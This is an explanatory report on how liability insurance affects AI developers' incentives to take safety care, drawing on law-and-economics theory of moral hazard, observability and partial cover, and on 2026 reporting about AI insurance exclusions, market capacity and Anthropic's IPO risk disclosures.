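# Liability insurance and deterrence when AI developers' safety effort cannot be observed

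## Why does it matter whether an insurer can see how careful a developer is?

Under liability insurance, an insurer pays the damages its customer owes for harming other people. Most liability payments to victims now come from insurers. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, the Harvard professor of law and economics Steven Shavell calculates from earlier research that American insurers made about 93.5% of the $65.2bn in liability payments in 1990.

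Liability insurance was slow to win acceptance. Courts make injurers pay partly to compensate victims and partly to encourage people to take care, and insurance can weaken that encouragement because the insurer pays instead. Shavell cites the legal scholar Tunc, who says liability insurance would have seemed immoral at the start of the nineteenth century. The Soviet Union banned it. Some of that worry survives in American law, which in places disallows cover for punitive damages and for many intentional wrongs.

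Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An accident with such a model could hurt a great many people who never bought or used it. If an insurer pays their damages, the developer may no longer have a financial reason to prevent the accident. Economists say this depends on what the insurer knows about the developer's precautions.

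### How liability is supposed to produce care

Deterrence is the effect of expected liability on behavior. The law has two basic liability rules for accidents. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, a standard called due care. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, why either rule can lead a firm to take the same precautions. A strictly liable firm bears the cost of both its precautions and its accidents, so it takes a precaution whenever that costs less than the harm it can expect to avoid. A firm under the negligence rule meets the standard because it would otherwise be liable for the harm it causes. It does no more than that because further precautions would cost money without reducing its liability. If the court sets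 the standard at the right level, both firms take the same precautions.

Under strict liability, however, a court only has to establish the harm and who caused it, while under negligence it must also determine how much care the injurer should have taken and how much they took. Courts can't observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. Negligence gives drivers no reason to check it, because a legal standard can't cover behavior that nobody can verify afterwards. Strict liability does give them a reason, because drivers who neglect the mirror have more accidents and pay for them.

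Care also differs from activity level. Care is what a developer does to make its activity less dangerous, such as safety research, testing or safeguards. Activity level is how much of the risky activity the developer does, however carefully, and it depends on how many models the developer deploys, how widely and how soon. A developer with a model nearly ready for release takes more care if it tests the model for two more months and fixes the faults it finds. It lowers its activity level if, without changing its testing, it releases the model to ten thousand users instead of ten million.

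Testing more carefully and serving fewer users may both prevent accidents, but negligence liability encourages only the first. A developer that has tested as thoroughly as the law requires owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how many users to serve. Shavell derives the general result that negligence leaves activity levels too high, because courts judge how carefully someone did something and mostly do not ask whether they should have done less of it. Under strict liability, each additional user increases the damages the developer expects to pay.

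It is not settled which liability rule would govern a frontier developer. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect American courts to apply negligence, products liability or the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to AI accidents, depending on the circumstances. Products liability makes a commercial seller strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, while the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities makes liability strict where the risk stays high even with reasonable care. Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents, which plan and act on someone's behalf.

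### What an insurance policy takes over

A company pays a premium for insurance, but the cover it gets depends heavily on the policy's terms, which can leave large parts of a loss uninsured.

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay. Under a general liability policy dated May 2026, the American insurer DAN Risk Retention Group (2026) caps the damages it will pay, and its duty to defend the customer in court ends once settlements, judgments and medical expenses have used up the limit. Many policies have one limit for each claim and another for the whole policy period. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, gives the example of a technology company with a $5m limit per claim and a data breach that affects 100,000 customers. If those customers bring 50 lawsuits, the insurer still owes at most $5m, because all the lawsuits arise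 from a single error. A company that wants more cover can buy excess insurance, which pays for covered losses above the ordinary policy's dollar limit (Texas Department of Insurance, *Commercial general liability insurance*).

An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy. Exclusions largely determine what a broad policy covers. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the national association of American state insurance regulators, defines comprehensive general liability cover as cover for all business liabilities that the contract does not specifically exclude. A policy also has conditions, which the customer must meet to collect.

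A customer's retention is the part of a loss that it bears itself. Some retention is deliberate, such as a deductible, which is the amount of each loss the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. The rest arises when a loss exceeds the policy's limit. A firm with a $10m deductible and $200m of cover above it, facing a judgment for $1,000m, retains $800m, made up of the first $10m and the $790m beyond $210m. If the firm does not have $800m, economists call it judgment-proof. Its victims are not fully compensated, and the part it could never have paid gave it no reason to be careful.

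Full cover pays all of a customer's liability, and partial cover pays only some of it. Theorists usually start from full cover because its effect on incentives is starkest, although Trout judges that existing policies leave catastrophic AI accidents largely uninsured.

### Moral hazard and the premium

Moral hazard is the fall in care that follows when someone else bears the loss and cannot charge according to the care taken. It does not require anyone to cheat. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $20m on a testing programme that would prevent some claims. If an insurer pays every claim and charges the same premium either way, the programme saves the company nothing. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral hazard*, describe the simplest case, in which the insurer sees that an accident has happened but has no information about what the customer did to prevent it. The insurer can then only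 insure against the accident itself, and the customer will normally take less care than society would want.

Shavell imagines a precaution that costs $1,000 and lowers the injurer's expected liability by $3,000. If the insurer can observe the precaution, it will charge a fully covered customer $3,000 less for taking it, so the customer takes it, just as an uninsured injurer would. If the insurer cannot observe it, the premium stays the same either way, so the customer would spend $1,000 and only the insurer would save money.

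Observability is central because an insurer can tie the premium only to care it can observe. Full cover does no harm to deterrence if the premium varies with the developer's care, but it removes the incentive to be careful if the premium does not. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell 1979) is organised around the distinction between care that insurers observe and care that they do not, and *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) applies that distinction to the choice between strict liability and negligence.

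Governments often require people who do dangerous things, such as driving, to carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements tend to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and to dilute them when insurers cannot. An insurance mandate could therefore make AI developers more careful or less, depending on whether insurers can observe their care. Weil and colleagues think premiums tied to safety standards and certification could give developers a financial reason to put safety first, much as car insurers give discounts for safe driving. That works only if the standards and certificates track the care that prevents accidents.

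The claim concerns only damages. A developer may also fear losing its customers, and insurance does not cover that loss. Trout argues that this market pressure provides much of the deterrence that liability would when the victims are a firm's own customers, but far less when they are strangers. The catastrophes people fear from frontier AI would largely harm strangers, so if insurance weakened the incentive that liability creates, little else would replace it.

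Liability without insurance is also an imperfect deterrent. Founders can be overconfident, and a judgment-proof firm ignores losses it could never pay. An insured firm, by contrast, owes a premium every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Trout argues that insurers can sometimes leave an industry safer than liability alone would, even after accounting for moral hazard. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research but has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, his survey of cases includes evidence on both sides. Some insurers have audited their customers and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risk to win business or helped customers hide damaging information.

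### Seeing care and proving it

Trout lists the tools insurers use against moral hazard: deductibles, premiums set for each customer, monitoring, safety coaching, conditions on cover, and refusal to pay when a customer has broken the terms. A deductible works even if the insurer knows nothing about how the customer behaves. Nearly all the others need information about the customer, and how good it must be varies by tool.

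Care is observable if the insurer can learn about it before setting the premium or while the policy runs. The insurer can act on what it learns without having to prove it. If its engineers visit a developer and think the safety team is too small, the insurer can quote a higher premium next year or decline to renew.

Contractible evidence is evidence of care that both parties can write into a policy and a court can verify. The insurer needs it to hold the customer to a promise after fixing the premium. A clause requiring "an adequate safety team" would invite years of legal dispute, whereas a judge can check whether a developer obeyed a clause forbidding release until a named outside laboratory has run a listed set of tests. Terms like that can work even for an insurer that can't observe anything in advance. Shavell points out that if the insurer can establish the level of care after an accident,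 it can sell a policy that denies cover to a customer who fell below a stipulated level, and the customer, knowing this, has the right incentive from the beginning.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault in AI systems, argues that the market requires such evidence, because an insurer cannot rationally offer cover if it cannot assess how likely or how large its losses will be. The paper also argues that concrete, auditable criteria would let insurers tie AI premiums to particular safety practices. Its precedent is cyber insurance, which by its account began with broad, expensive policies and moved to specialised ones that require and reward specific security controls.

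Some of a developer's care cannot be assessed by anyone outside the firm. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test, but it is much harder to establish, before or after an accident, whether the staff investigated an odd result or found a reason to ignore it. Such care is like a driver's use of the rear-view mirror, which a court cannot observe. Strict liability without insurance still encourages it, because the injurer pays for the accidents that result from neglecting it, and the court doesn't have to judge how careful the injurer was. Under full cover, the insurer pays for those accidents, and it cannot observe this care any better than the court can. Insurance therefore removes some of strict liability's advantage over negligence, unless the insurer finds a way to observe the care or leaves part of the loss with its customer.

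Trout concentrates on care because it is usually harder for an insurer to assess than activity level, and therefore harder to encourage. For example, a developer can count its users more easily than it can show how seriously it took a warning.

### What a frontier developer can do

A frontier developer can make an accident less likely by paying for safety researchers, computing time for their work, and safeguards that block dangerous uses. It can also test its models for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, before and after release, and act on what it finds. Finally, it can limit deployment by delaying a release, opening a model to a few customers first, or keeping it inside the company.

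Restraint can be a form of care, as when a delay gives engineers time to repair a fault, or a reduction in activity level, as when a developer releases the same unrepaired model to fewer people. An insurer would also need different evidence for each kind of effort. Accounts record spending but do not show what the money achieved. An evaluation produces a report, but the developer may have written it. A decision not to release something may leave no public trace.

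In a hypothetical example, an accident with a developer's model would cost $1,000m. With no safety work, the chance of an accident is 10% a year. Standard safety work costs $20m a year and reduces the chance to 5%. Standard and extra work together cost $50m a year and reduce it to 3%.

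## How much of their liability do frontier developers pass to insurers?

Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent a loss only if the insurer would pay for that loss. Frontier developers buy liability insurance, but most of it is ordinary business cover that insurers designed before anyone sold AI agents, and its limits are small compared with the harm a powerful model could do.

### The policies developers hold

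Trout describes three kinds of policy that might pay when someone sues over an AI system. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in a technology firm's products and services. It might pay if a developer negligently built an agent that gave a customer false information or put a bug in the customer's code. Some of these policies also cover intellectual property claims. Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries to other people and damage to their property, so it might pay if an agent built into a factory robot hurt a worker. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and hacking. Trout thinks cyber policies would seldom pay when the victim blames the developer for creating the security hole, although some might.

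Developers hold general liability and cyber policies partly because large business customers expect their suppliers to have them. According to Trout, insurance brokers expect existing policies, including those that customers buy to cover their own losses, to pay for most or all kinds of AI loss seen so far, such as losses from chatbots' false statements and from copyright violations. He concludes that insurers already cover most of the liability from small accidents.

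That conclusion rests on what brokers expect, which is weaker evidence than a record of paid claims. Brokers also earn money by arranging these policies. Even a loss of a type that a policy covers may exceed the policy's limit. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5bn settlement of a copyright case against Anthropic.

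### Silent cover

Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither explicitly covers AI losses nor excludes them, so the customer must rely on its general wording. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are covered silently, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times in October 2026.

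A customer with silent cover cannot be sure that the insurer will pay. The National Law Review describes some arguments an insurer could make. It could argue that an injury was not an "occurrence", the kind of event a liability policy covers, because the company deployed the AI intentionally. It could also argue that a cyber policy covers hacking but not a model's bad answers. But Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous insurance contracts in the customer's favour.

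Cyber policies usually exclude deaths and injuries. The American broker Dennis Hendrickson considers this one of the most important gaps in current cover, according to a CNBC report relayed in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told CNBC that by the end of 2026 there could be more than 2,000 cases worldwide in which AI played some part in a death. General liability policies would be the natural place to look for cover, but insurers have begun adding exclusions to them.

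Silent cover is also bad for deterrence. An insurer that never meant to cover AI accidents probably did not account for them in its premium, and is even less likely to have offered a discount to developers that test their models thoroughly. If a court then makes the insurer pay, the developer has passed on the loss for a premium that did not depend on how careful it was.

### How insurers are excluding AI

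Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from general liability policies, and another applies to products liability cover. The National Law Review notes that "arising out of" is broad, because the insurer may not have to show that the AI was the only cause of the harm. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute" in several specialist liability policies, which could extend to claims about developing or deploying AI as well as using it.

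An exclusion for generative AI could remove nearly all of a frontier developer's cover for claims about its models, since most of what those models do is generative AI. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions would lose only a small part of its cover.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. That is about 48 per state, and since insurers often file the same wording in many states, far fewer than 2,369 companies are involved. Filing an exclusion doesn't commit an insurer to using it. American International Group (AIG) and Chubb, for example, can use Verisk's exclusions in future, and AIG told the Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited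 and advises companies to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or intellectual property, which insurers can also apply to AI claims.

Buyers have some power to resist AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer did so. Cyber insurance went through a similar dispute. Insurers at first unintentionally covered hacking under policies that did not mention it, then excluded it, and eventually sold separate policies for it.

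### Policies written for AI

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50m. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0bn (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so it took in $50m about every six and a half hours. A developer might combine policies from several insurers, but it would need twenty of that size to cover a $1bn accident.

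The terms can be narrow too. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, and only for its declared use. This is a problem for a company that often replaces its models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. A policy that listed only their predecessors would cover neither. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems, which the customer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so a frontier developer might have trouble showing that such an exclusion did not apply.

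Developers may still find a small policy worth having. The Journal reports that insurers sell these policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to bear some of it.

### The limits of commercial capacity

Specialist AI insurers told the Journal that the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens, perhaps hundreds, of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the British AI insurer Testudo, said that these companies want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo has an interest in saying that demand exceeds supply. But Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, also said there was too little capacity for the risks the AI boom is creating, although he expects that to change.

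Trout estimates how much cover could exist by looking at the largest policies in other industries. Airlines and nuclear operators have individual policies in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several, but he estimates that none has more than $20bn in total, which he takes to be the limit of commercial insurability. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, have a combined surplus of about $1.1tn. Surplus is what an insurer owns beyond what it owes. A single $20bn payment would use up almost 2% of the combined surplus, which also has to support all the insurers' other policies, including those for hurricanes and car crashes.

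The $20bn figure is only a rough upper bound. It comes from industries that insurers have covered for decades, and nobody has shown that insurers would risk as much on a technology with so little claims history. The cover Lewin-Smith described, which developers can buy today, is far smaller. The $1,000m accident in the worked example falls between these two amounts. Insurers have written larger policies for airlines, so they might one day cover such an accident in full, but Munich Re's present policy would pay at most 5% of it.

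Higher limits would still leave some catastrophes uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If criminals used a model to shut down an electricity grid, the developer's insurer might refuse to pay anything. Even without an exclusion, a limit per claim could cap the payment for a single fault in a model, however many people it harmed. Trout therefore judges that catastrophic AI accidents are largely uninsured.

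### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that insuring a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". CBS News quotes the warning in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company must publish a registration statement describing its business and risks before it can sell shares to the American public, and Anthropic's came out on 26 October 2026.

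Anthropic also warns about less extreme losses. According to a separate article in the National Law Review, the company says its existing insurance may not be enough for liabilities arising from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour, or their use in high-risk settings. It also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers adds that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without limit. Because Anthropic's insurance is limited, its liability under these promises could exceed its cover.

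These warnings are limited evidence. Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. The quoted passages also don't give the size of Anthropic's policies. Still, a company trying to attract investors would have liked to say its catastrophic risks were insured, and its account is consistent with what insurers and Trout say.

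Anthropic amended the statement at least twice before the sale. Rijo reports that one amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, and Observer reports that another, on 10 November, set a price range for the shares. OpenAI has not yet had to make a comparable disclosure to public investors. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027.

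A developer that can't buy enough cover may set money aside for claims or create a captive, an insurance company that it owns. If the captive keeps the risk, the developer still bears the loss through its subsidiary, so its incentive to prevent accidents remains. A captive that buys insurance from outside companies passes some of the loss on to them. If a law required developers to carry insurance, Trout would not let them satisfy it with a captive that insures only its owner.

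### Routine and catastrophic losses

Moral hazard is therefore possible today mainly for routine losses, such as those from a chatbot's false statements, which existing policies mostly cover. A developer whose premium doesn't depend on how well it tests its models has little financial reason to prevent these losses, except to keep its customers.

For the $1,000m accident, by contrast, a developer with a $50m policy would retain $950m of the loss. Anthropic, at least, could have paid that, since it had about $131bn on hand before it sold shares (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Standard safety work would reduce the developer's own expected loss by $47.5m a year, compared with $50m if it had no insurance, so the work is still well worth its $20m cost. Some of that work would also prevent routine accidents, which reduces the moral hazard from insuring them.

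Developers now bear most catastrophic losses themselves, but insurers or the government could take on more of them. Many insurers see AI as a future source of business, and some industry officials have asked the American government to provide a backstop by paying for some of the liability. Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to cover catastrophic AI accidents on a large scale unless the law requires developers to buy insurance, and he says such a requirement would change the present situation more than any other insurance mandate. If cover grew, how well the insurer or the government could observe developers' care would matter for catastrophes too.

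## When does full cover leave deterrence intact?

Full cover leaves deterrence intact if the insurer lowers the premium by as much as the developer's care lowers expected claims. Restating results from his 1979 and 1982 articles, Shavell starts from a simplified model in which injurers can reduce the risk of an accident by spending money on care. The harm is purely financial, victims always sue, liability is strict, and the injurer can afford to pay. Injurers and victims are risk-averse, meaning they would rather pay a fixed sum than face a gamble that costs the same on average. Insurers compete, so they charge an actuarially fair premium, one equal to the claims they expect on average.

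### The efficient amount of care

Let x be what a developer spends on care in a year, p(x) the chance of an accident that year at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident does, in dollars. The expected annual harm is p(x)H, and the efficient level of care is the x that minimizes x + p(x)H. Another dollar of care is worth spending as long as it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar.

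In the worked example, H is $1,000m.

| Safety work | Cost of care, x | Chance of accident, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)H | Total, x + p(x)H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| Standard | $20m | 5% | $50m | $70m |
| Standard and extra | $50m | 3% | $30m | $80m |

Standard work has the lowest total cost because the extra work would cost another $30m and prevent only $20m of expected harm. The efficient level of care is therefore below the highest available.

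An uninsured developer under strict liability pays x for safety work and an average of p(x)H in damages. These costs add up to the totals in the table, so it chooses standard work.

### Premiums that vary with care

Suppose the developer buys full cover from an insurer that can observe its safety work. A fair premium is p(x)H, which is $100m with no work, $50m with standard work and $30m with the extra work. The developer pays x for care and p(x)H for insurance, the same total as before, so it still chooses standard work. It no longer faces a 5% chance of a $1,000m bill.

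According to Arnott and Stiglitz (1989), the standard results on market efficiency still hold when people can influence the accidents they insure against, provided their efforts to prevent them are observable.

The discount can be smaller than the insurer's saving. Standard work reduces expected claims by $50m and costs the developer $20m, so a discount of just over $20m is enough to get the developer to do it, and the insurer keeps almost $30m. This margin exists because the example has only three levels of care. If a developer can adjust its spending a little at a time, an insurer that passes on only part of each saving will get somewhat less care.

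### Premiums that ignore care

If the insurer cannot observe the safety work, it has to charge one premium, P, whatever the developer does. The developer's costs are then P with no work, P + $20m with standard work and P + $50m with the extra work, so doing no work is cheapest whatever the value of P.

The insurer can predict this, so it charges $100m. If it charged $50m in the hope that the developer would do standard work, the developer would skip the work and the insurer would lose $50m a year on average.

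The developer spends $100m a year instead of $70m because the insurer can't check a promise to do the standard safety work. It would gain up to $30m a year by finding a way to prove its care. That incentive depends on the insurer charging the full $100m. If the insurer has underpriced the risk, as it may have done with silent cover, the developer can do no safety work and leave the insurer with the loss.

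### Full cover under negligence

The argument is different under a negligence rule. Suppose courts require standard work and never make mistakes. A developer that spends $20m on standard work owes nothing for an accident. To skip the work without bearing the liability, it would need a policy covering its negligence, at a fair premium of $100m. Shavell concludes that nobody would buy such a policy, so insurance would not weaken the incentive that the negligence rule creates.

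Danzon (1985) notes in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice* that American doctors typically had almost complete cover against negligence claims. This contradicts the standard theory's predictions that careful people don't need insurance under a negligence rule and that insurers who can't observe care leave part of each loss with the customer. She attributes the demand for cover to courts' errors in deciding what counts as negligent. Her evidence also suggests that full cover is a realistic assumption, at least in medicine.

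### Imperfect evidence of care

Most insurers have only partial knowledge of how careful their customers are. They may have a test result or an inspection report that is sometimes wrong. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when such evidence is worth using. He studies a contract between a principal and an agent whose effort the principal cannot see, which also describes an insurer and its customer. The contract can depend on the outcome alone, such as whether an accident happens, or on both the outcome and another signal.

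Holmstrom proves that using the signal can make both parties better off if and only if it is informative, meaning that it provides information about effort that the outcome does not. Let f(z, y; a) be the probability of outcome z and signal y when the agent's effort is a. The signal is uninformative if f equals g(z, y) × h(z, a), because the probability of each signal, given the outcome, then does not depend on effort.

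In one of his examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine keeps running, but the machine can also break down because of a component outside the repairman's control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the two can agree a better contract, under which the repairman earns more when the failure was not in his part of the machine.

Economists call this result the informativeness principle, and Shavell independently proved part of it. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a standard textbook counts it among the few general results in the theory of moral hazard. The principle holds even for very noisy signals, because a small enough reward for a good signal adds almost no risk for either party but still gives the agent a reason to try harder. Holmstrom therefore thinks even "the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides.

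Suppose the insurer's only evidence is a yearly audit. A developer that has done standard work passes 90% of the time, and one that has done no work passes 30% of the time. Assume for now that a developer can improve its chances of passing only by doing the work. The insurer provides full cover and gives a discount, D, to developers that pass. A developer that does the work receives 0.9D on average, and one that doesn't receives 0.3D, so doing the work gains the developer 0.6D. Since the work costs $20m, it is worth doing if D is more than $33.3m.

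If the discount for passing an audit is $40m, the insurer can break even on a careful developer by charging $86m after a failed audit and $46m after a pass. The careful developer pays an average premium of $50m plus $20m for safety work, or $70m in total. A careless developer pays an average premium of $74m and spends nothing on safety. Doing the safety work is therefore $4m cheaper, even though the insurer never observes it.

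A less accurate audit requires a larger discount. If careless developers passed 80% of the time, the discount would have to exceed $200m. With a discount of about that size, the insurer would break even by charging $30m after a pass and $230m after a failure. A careful developer would then have a one-in-ten chance of failing and paying the extra $200m. If the two pass rates were one percentage point apart, the discount would have to exceed $2,000m, twice the cost of the accident. The developer would be fully covered against accidents but would face a larger risk from the audit than the one it had insured.

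The informativeness principle does not rule out this problem. Holmstrom's proof assumes that the signal is free, that the agent can adjust effort by small amounts, and that the agent is already making some effort. He also says that the principle does not show how valuable a signal is, and that its value may occasionally be negligible. In the worked example, a $20m discount based on the original audit would give the developer only $12m back for $20m of work, so the developer still would not do the work. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gains from making a signal more precise can fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens.

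An audit can't be worth more than perfect observation, which is worth $30m a year in the example. An insurer can save money by auditing only a random sample of customers, or only those that have had an accident. Holmstrom notes that both methods still produce informative signals. If the insurer audited only after an accident, a careful developer would have an accident and fail the audit in 0.5% of years (5% × 10%), and a careless one in 7% (10% × 70%). The penalty for failing would have to exceed about $308m to make care more profitable than carelessness. The insurer would pay for far fewer audits, but the developer would no longer have full cover, because it would bear the penalty itself.

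Insurers can also treat the accident record as evidence of care and raise the premium after a claim. Shavell notes that the prospect of a higher premium gives even a fully covered customer some reason to be careful. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, point out that repeating a one-year policy does not improve incentives if customers differ only in effort that the insurer can't see. Future premiums do improve incentives if customers also differ in some hidden, lasting way, because an accident then suggests that the customer is a bad risk. When accidents are rare, however, the record accumulates slowly. In the worked example, a careful developer has a 95% chance of getting through a year without an accident and a careless one has a 90% chance, so one such year does very little to distinguish them.

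### Why firms buy insurance

In Shavell's model, injurers buy insurance because they are risk-averse. The model fits a family with one house better than it fits a large company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many firms and so are less exposed to a loss at any one of them.

A company that was indifferent to risk and could pay for any accident would not need fair insurance. It could keep the whole liability, and it would take efficient care for the same reason an uninsured developer does. Harris and Raviv (1979) find that nobody gains from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because letting the agent bear the risk already solves the incentive problem.

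Companies buy liability insurance anyway, and customer pressure is only one possible reason. Parra and Winter conjecture that companies are often paying for the insurer's help in managing risk, and not only for protection against losses. If so, an insurer might make a developer safer through advice as well as through the premium, but only if it knows something about AI safety that the developer doesn't.

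Once a developer has full cover, its reason for buying the policy matters much less. Whether it bought out of fear or because a customer insisted, it will do standard work if doing so reduces the premium by more than $20m.

### Competition and the price of cover

Competition makes insurers pass their savings on. If an insurer charged a careful developer $100m, a rival could offer the same cover for $60m and still expect a $10m profit. The rival can do this only if it can also observe the developer's care. If the first insurer learned about the safety work through a private inspection, the developer might get no cheaper offer, and the insurer could keep the saving.

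Parra and Winter also assume that each customer has a single insurance contract, but a frontier developer might need many. If twenty insurers each covered $50m of the $1,000m accident, standard work would save each of them $2.5m in expected claims. The developer would do the work only if more than eight of them passed on their whole saving. Each insurer would also have less reason to pay for an audit, since most of the benefit would go to the others.

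Real premiums also include a loading, which covers the insurer's expenses and profit. With a loading of 30%, the developer would pay $130m in total with no safety work, $85m with standard work and $89m with the extra work, so it would still choose standard work. With a loading above 50%, the extra work would become cheapest, because each accident the developer prevented would also save it the insurer's charges. A high price for cover therefore does not necessarily weaken care, as long as the loading is a percentage of expected claims. Franzoni (2026) studies liability law when insurance is costly and finds that the efficient standard of care can depend on the loading.

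### Damages that fall short of the harm

A fair premium reflects the damages the insurer expects to pay. These may be less than the harm, because courts may undervalue an injury or victims may be unable to prove who caused it. If expected damages for the $1,000m accident were $300m, standard work would lower the fair premium by $15m. The developer would not spend $20m on that work to save $15m, even though it would prevent $50m of expected harm.

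Insurance does not cause this failure, because an uninsured developer would make the same choice. At best, full cover when care is observed preserves the incentive that liability creates, even if that incentive is too weak. Shavell notes that requiring full cover would not solve the problem of injurers who escape liability. He analyses injurers with too few assets to pay as a separate problem in *The judgment proof problem* (1986).

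### What the insurer must know

An insurer that can observe x still needs to know p(x), the effect of that care on the chance of an accident. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, insurers find out about care by requiring long application forms, inspecting sites before selling environmental liability cover, and imposing stiff penalties on customers who misrepresent their risks. These methods can establish that a developer spent $20m on testing, but not how much the testing reduced the risk.

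If the insurer believed that standard work reduced the chance of an accident only from 10% to 9%, it would offer a discount of $10m and the developer would not do the work. Overestimating the effect of safety work leads to too much spending. If the insurer believed that the extra work reduced the chance from 5% to 1%, when it actually reduces it to 3%, it would offer a further discount of $40m. The developer would then spend $30m to prevent $20m of expected harm.

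An uninsured developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, while a fully insured one responds to the insurer's estimate. Full cover is therefore an advantage if the developer is overconfident and the insurer is better informed. Car insurers can estimate p(x) from records of many accidents. Nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI, so an insurer would have to rely mainly on judgement to estimate how safety work affects them.

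### Whether to ban liability insurance

In the worked example, full cover with hidden care doubles the chance of an accident. Shavell nevertheless concludes that a ban on full cover would do no good if damages equal the harm and injurers can pay them in full. When insurers can observe care, injurers already take the right amount, so a ban would only remove their protection against risk.

When insurers cannot observe care, a ban on liability insurance would make injurers more careful, but Shavell argues that it would still leave society worse off. Victims would gain nothing, because strict liability compensates them in full however many accidents there are, and injurers would lose insurance they wanted to buy. In the worked example, full cover costs the developer $30m a year more than it would spend on standard work and average damages without insurance. The developer would choose to buy it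 only if protection against a $1,000m bill were worth at least that extra $30m a year. Shavell expects most such injurers to prefer partial cover, which is cheaper because it leaves them some reason to be careful. He rejects a law requiring full cover on the same grounds.

Shavell's argument against restricting liability insurance assumes that money can make victims whole, which it cannot do for people who die. He replies that courts should then set damages high enough to produce the right amount of care, which would leave no reason to restrict insurance. He accepts that actual awards may be too low, and that restricting insurance might then be a second-best remedy. He also thinks a ban could help if injurers often escape liability or can't pay, provided that insurers cannot observe care and the gain in safety outweighs the injurers' loss of protection. The case against a ban is therefore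 stronger for an accident costing $1 billion, which a company like Anthropic could pay for, than for a catastrophe whose victims no developer could compensate.

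## Does partial cover restore the incentive to take care?

An insurer that cannot observe a developer's care can still give the developer a reason to be careful by covering only part of any loss. The developer pays the rest, so it gains from preventing accidents.

### Why the best policy is partial

Parra and Winter consider a risk-averse customer whose care is hidden and who can buy insurance at a fair price. They show that some cover is always better than none and that full cover is never best. A customer with full cover is equally well off whether or not an accident happens, so it would hardly notice the extra risk from giving up a little cover. Doing so would give it some reason to take care, which would make accidents less likely and lower the fair premium. An accident would leave a customer with no cover much poorer, so the first few dollars of cover are valuable to it, and they barely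 reduce its care.

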